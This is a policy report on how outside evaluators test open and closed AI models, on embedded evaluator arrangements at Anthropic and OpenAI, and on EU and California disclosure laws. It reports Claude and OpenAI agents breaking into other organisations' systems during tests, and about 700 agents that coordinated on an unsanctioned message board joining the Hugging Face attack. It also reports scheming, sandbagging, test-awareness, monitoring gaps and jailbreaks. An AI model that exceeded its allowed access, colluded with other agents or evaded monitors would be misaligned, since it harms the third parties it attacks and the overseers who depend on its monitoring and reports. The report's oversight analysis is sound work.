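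Open models may also look worse partly because people can examine them more closely. The UK AI Security Institute lists widespread outside testing as a benefit of open weights. If an open and a closed model had the same number of flaws, outsiders would probably find more of them in the open one. SaferAI, for example, could finish its cyber test on GLM-5.2 but not on Claude, which made its comparison uneven. Closed models have many flaws too. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also maintains that open-weight systems aren't inherently less secure.

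This is a good reason not to rank models by the number of flaws people have found in them. But it doesn't explain missing safety reports, because closer scrutiny can reveal that a report is missing but doesn't stop a developer from writing one. Z.ai could have published a safety framework for GLM-5.2 whether or not SaferAI tested the model.

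## How outsiders test closed models

Unlike open-weight developers, closed developers control who tests their models. Anyone with an account can prompt the released model, and a few organisations test versions the public never gets. Since August 2026, a small number of evaluators have also worked inside the companies.

### The public API

Anyone can test a model through a public API without approval, using their own prompts and publishing what they like. Others can then repeat the queries, which helps to catch mistakes. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then noticed that every number in the test was prime. The older version had nearly always answered that a number was prime, while the newer one nearly always answered that it wasn't.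 The model's behaviour had changed, but it had probably never been good at the task. These outside tests did not reveal what OpenAI had altered.

Outsiders can use carefully chosen queries to extract a little of what a company wants to keep private about its model. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of weights from two small, older OpenAI models through the API for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder. A company can likewise withdraw any other feature that testers rely on.

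API testers also see only the product with its safeguards on. SaferAI's unfinished cyber test of Claude Opus 4.7 showed how readily the model refuses, but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

### Researcher-access programmes

Some companies help outside researchers with the cost. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic has a similar programme for work on safety and alignment. Each company chooses recipients based on their proposals, and most recipients get the same models as paying customers. On a model priced like Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $1,000 would pay for about a dozen long runs on AISI's simulated network.

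Researchers can usually publish what they learn about a released model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. One extract exempts non-commercial research from confidentiality if the results come from a generally available version. Researchers need OpenAI's written approval to publish results from any other version.

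Bounty programmes are stricter. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous biology questions. It chose the participants and made them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some secrecy makes sense because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but an agreement that covers all findings also stops participants from telling the public how hard the safeguards were to beat.

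### Tests before release

Government institutes and specialist contractors can test a model before its public release if the developer invites them. In a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said its testers included the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in models) and Pattern Labs. For the o3 model, outside testers received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates.

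These testers see much more than API users do. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers working on cyberattacks and biology access to versions with and without safeguards. Others could read the model's chain of thought directly, which can show whether it is deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result, but an assessor that hopes for more work still has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

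Under the contract extracts, a contractor must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The outputs of unreleased models are confidential, as is anything the contractor discovers by using them. If OpenAI shelved a model after a bad result, the contractor could therefore need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone why. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR disclosed in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

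Government institutes have more freedom to publish bad news. On 4 August 2026, AISI published a report on its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the test ran without the usual cyber safeguards. AISI published the report even though it was embarrassing for both AISI and Anthropic. It no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

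### System cards

Most readers learn about pre-release tests from the system card, which the company writes. A card for a leading model typically has only a few general sentences on training data, then many pages on dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards, with summaries of what outside testers found.

Some cards include findings that reflect badly on the model. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it found so much scheming (pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge). Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a more recent assessment, from July 2026, which compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier OpenAI models and with its own pre-release checkpoints.

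The company also decides whether and when to publish a card. In 2025, Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could start using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying the model wasn't frontier. Outsiders can repeat some of a card's tests on the released model, but not those the company ran on early checkpoints or on versions without safeguards.

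### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model comes too late for some dangers, and gives three reasons. A model might do serious damage while the company is using it internally, before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo says a test of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo was already trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but its point about timing holds, since a test can't prevent damage that happened before the test began.

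METR ran an early version of such an assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged ongoing "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

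Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

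A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The nonprofit Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

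| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
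| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
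| Other terms on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The biggest difference is that Anthropic's redaction categories are meant to be exceptions, whereas "non-public information" could cover almost everything an evaluator learns inside OpenAI. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted findings.

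METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the access agreed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

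Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI let the evaluators in voluntarily, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise, and Transluce's own description of its access supports him.

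### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The clearest example of what a reviewer can add came from a fairly light review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access announced five days earlier. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

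Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (acting on aims their developer didn't intend). It gives three reasons. First, the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Second, the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and undetected severe misalignment is unlikely. Third, if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxing (running the model in a closed-off environment) would probably limit the damage.

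METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR was therefore relying mostly on the first layer of Anthropic's argument, which gets weaker as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

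The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this, but readers can't judge for themselves how serious the weaknesses were because they can't see the examples.

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 risk report. METR saw five redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that the section didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

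In November, METR published a much deeper investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

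METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, while its October announcement allowed redactions only in narrow categories. This may be because METR started work in August, before the announcement.

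The light review was published without redactions, while the deep one had most of its key evidence redacted. This is probably because an evaluator who sees more secrets has more that the company will want to remove.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders couldn't have reached that judgement from the released models alone.

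### What inside access reveals

Public weights let outsiders study only one finished model. Embedded evaluators can also study models that the company hasn't released and may never release. Anthropic's risk report covers Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

Outsiders with internal access can also see how a company uses its own models. METR could estimate how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI because it had internal data and could ask employees about their work. Outsiders can't learn from a downloaded model how many of its developer's experiments an AI ran.

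Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found all four itself, the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, after noticing that the scan had missed some transcripts. It noticed this only because it was preparing transcripts that METR had asked for. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

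In its August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Outsiders could not have learned this by questioning the released model.

Evaluators with inside access can also check whether safeguards work. A company might truthfully say that it monitors its models, but an evaluator needs the records to find out what the monitoring misses. OpenAI and METR have run one stress test of OpenAI's monitors and provisionally agreed to another.

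Outsiders lack the same information about open developers. People who download Kimi K3.1 Pro can't tell from its weights whether Moonshot has had similar incidents or how it monitors the models it uses internally.

### What inside access lacks

Only a few people from a small group of organisations have this access. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public knows about both. With open weights, hundreds of groups can look for different problems, and some of those groups will have no ties to the industry.

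Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would usually have to step aside. However, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of its models, and has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic won't have liked. Its record so far is better than one would expect from Gyges's argument.

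Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss those examiners.

Outsiders cannot repeat the work either. For example, METR's acceleration estimate depends on choices about the data. Using only Anthropic's models, METR found that scores on a combined measure of ability were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Including models from every developer reduced this to 1.4 times. METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. With the full internal data, other researchers could try to find out which explanation was right.

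In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra objects to relying on private judgement at all at this stage. An auditor normally checks a company against a settled standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that researchers can't develop such standards if the evidence stays hidden. Anthropic replies in effect that some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors. This may well be true of model architecture or a working attack, but it is a less convincing reason to keep all examples of failed monitoring private. A company could describe many such failures publicly after fixing them.

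Politicians have started to object to the redactions too. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November assessment and an explanation. Le Fil IA's *Le Parlement britannique exige la version non expurgée du rapport de sécurité* (2026) reports that he gave the company until 4 December. Giving the committee the full version would let more people check METR's reasoning, but other researchers couldn't repeat the analysis unless the committee published the data.

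### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on its employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking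 out".

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a reasonable rule about sensitive information, but enforcing it this way may still have frightened other employees. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and what permission they had, and the public statements don't make either clear.

The agreements OpenAI announced five weeks later put more formal limits on such conversations. If an employee who isn't on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules reduce the risk that Apollo publishes rumours, but an employee who is worried about management may not want management to know about the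 conversation beforehand.

### Legal protection for testers

People who test a public API have no contract with the company beyond its terms of use, and those terms often forbid what a safety tester needs to do. In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "paid someone to hack" its products, because the newspaper had used prompts that made the products reproduce its articles. The Times wasn't a typical tester, since it was suing OpenAI, but an independent researcher who tried similar prompts would have had reason to worry.

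Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for such testing. An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so the company could ask an independent body, such as a university, to vet applicants. The company would no longer decide alone who counts as a legitimate tester, and people whose accounts it had suspended could appeal.

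US law only partly protects outside testers. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover tests for bias or harmful advice, which aren't security flaws in the usual sense. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption for research on generative AI, mainly because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own services rather than from the copyright rule. An exemption wouldn't have stopped a company from closing a tester's account.

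In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues called for a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but a tester who finds one today may have to contact each company separately, under different rules and legal risks.

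## What the law makes each kind of developer disclose

Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies let them in, but laws in the European Union and California require developers to disclose some information. These laws don't require anyone to publish weights, a dataset or training code, and much of the information the EU requires goes to regulators and business customers instead of the public.

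### The EU's four duties

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the rules apply to developers anywhere in the world and to models they give away.

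Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public download site counts as putting it on the EU market. Being based outside the EU therefore doesn't exempt Moonshot and Ai2 from the rules, unless they clearly exclude the EU from distribution. The guidelines aren't binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

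The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives developers four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
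- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting opt-outs by rights holders
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template

Only the last of these produces something the public can read. Regulators must keep the technical documentation confidential. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

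Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public training summary because, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

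### What counts as open source

To earn the exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or makes companies ask for a separate licence once they have a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer can ask for credit, and it can restrict dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly single out particular users.

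The developer also can't make money from access to the model. According to the European Commission, a model fails this test if people can get it only through the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site, or if they must provide personal data for anything other than security. Developers can still sell optional services. Nomic's approach of giving a model away while selling an API and hosting would probably have passed.

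Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on using the model, including its abilities and limitations and how to build it into a product. These conditions don't require the training data or training code, so OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, could meet them even though OpenAI withheld its data. The Act is stricter about licences than everyday usage, but it requires less disclosure than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires detailed information about the training data.

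### Where the exemption ends

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can argue otherwise and the Commission can add other models. Developers of these models have all four duties, however open the model is. They must also notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

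A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, that gives about 2 × 10²², which is too little to count as general-purpose under the rough test. Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and six trillion tokens, comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is well above the general-purpose mark but far below the systemic-risk threshold. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so it would cross that threshold and lose the exemption. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, so this formula would overestimate their compute.

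People who modify an open model rarely take on any of these duties. The European Commission would normally treat someone as the developer of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For Olmo 3, that would be about 4 × 10²³ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Even then, the duties would cover only the modification. The threshold spares hobbyists paperwork, but it also lets someone strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result without documenting the change under these rules.

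### Three developers compared

Suppose three developers based outside the EU each release a new model in the EU in December 2026. One is a small nonprofit with a fully open model about the size of Olmo 3. Another is a large company that releases the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 but keeps its training data private. The third is a closed lab whose model took even more computing power to train.

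| | Small fully open developer | Large open-weight company | Closed frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Must publish | Must publish | Must publish |
| Weights, architecture and usage information | Must publish to keep the exemption | Its own choice | Its own choice |
| Copyright policy | Must have one | Must have one | Must have one |
| Technical documentation | Exempt | For regulators on request | For regulators on request |
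| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Must provide | Must provide |
| Risk tests, incident reports and security | Not required | Required | Required |
| EU representative | Exempt | Required | Required |

The open-weight company has the same duties as the closed lab. If its model had taken fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, it would have had the same duties as the nonprofit, while still keeping its data private.

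All three must publish the training summary, but none has to publish its dataset. Outsiders could check the nonprofit's summary against its dataset, but they would mostly have to trust the other two developers' summaries.

### What the EU is enforcing

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models itself and require changes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

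The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The official text marks every passage the Omnibus changed, and Article 53 has none of these marks.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the training summary. Euractiv had already found that many summaries were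 thin or missing a year after they became compulsory. The Commission also asked how much access some developers give outside evaluators, so regulators may end up knowing more about those arrangements than the public does.

A company that ignores a first request can get a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer. There appear to have been no fines so far. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that "The AI Act is fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That was optimistic, since the first questions had only just gone out. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A recall would also work much better on a closed model than on open weights.

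### California's frontier law

California has two disclosure laws, both in effect since 1 January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 80 times the estimated training compute of Olmo 3.

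Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must update it every year and report their risk assessments to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025). Goodwin (2025) says the law also sets up a way to report critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe the kind of information they removed.

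SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. An open-weight developer above both thresholds has the same duties as Anthropic, and one below both has none, however little it discloses. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and the law would have required one only if Z.ai had passed both thresholds. The law requires disclosure about the risks that developers of fully open models often leave out, but it is very unlikely to cover those developers.

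OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, California's attorney general sued the company over its cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of testing models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety. California could bring such claims without SB 53, so the case may not test the new law. But it does show that a company's published safety claims can be used against it in court, which might lead companies to make more accurate claims or vaguer ones.

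### California's training-data law

AB 2013 covers far more developers, because it applies to anyone who offers the public in California a generative AI system released since the start of 2022, even for free. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) finds no minimum company size and no general exemption for open weights. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. Anyone who releases a fine-tuned open model must also publish a training-data summary if the fine-tuning materially changed the model's performance. A small group with no disclosure duty in the EU may therefore have one in California.

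The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Developers don't have to list individual works. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and describes broad groups such as public material, data from partners and data from users. An illustrator could learn that OpenAI used public material, but not whether that material included a particular drawing. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such laws also leave out the practices, standards and reasoning behind a dataset. A fully open developer can reveal some of this by publishing its filtering code.

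AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI cites a legislative analysis that names California's unfair-competition law as the likely way to enforce it. In the main legal challenge so far, xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets. California replies that it wants only high-level facts about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

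In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in effect for now. California argues that the summaries are harmless because they are so general. That may help the state in court, but it is also conceding that the summaries won't reveal much.

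### Does releasing weights earn the exemption?

California's laws don't reward openness, so the debate over how to reward it is mainly about the EU. The AI Act's preamble treats a free and open-source model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. It also describes such models as contributing to research and economic growth. On this view, a developer that has already published the important facts shouldn't have to write them up again for an official.

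Supporters also worry about small groups, because the fine for breaking the rules can in theory reach €15 million even for a group as small as EleutherAI. Open developers already need help with the rules that remain. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, is meant to help them work out which exemptions apply.

These are good arguments for exempting Ai2, whose data, code and reports a regulator can download. They are much weaker for a company that releases weights and little else. *Beyond the Binary* argues that the word "open" often overstates how transparent a model is, and Islam and Zaman's audit found that open-weight releases disclosed far less about pretraining than fully open ones. Both kinds of release can get the same exemption. The technical documentation would describe how the developer trained and tested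 the model, which the weights don't show.

However, the public loses less from the exemption than this suggests, because the documents it waives would have gone to regulators and business customers, not the public. Exempt developers must still cooperate with the Commission, which can ask them for information. The main loss is that regulators can't count on a finished record of training and testing when something goes wrong, and a developer may struggle to reconstruct one months later.

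Lawmakers could fix this by giving the exemption only to developers that also publish their training code, their test results and a detailed account of their data. Ai2 would have little extra to do. An open-weight company could either publish more or write the same confidential documents as a closed competitor. Some companies might exclude the EU from their licences instead, but any that can pay to train a large model can probably afford the documentation.
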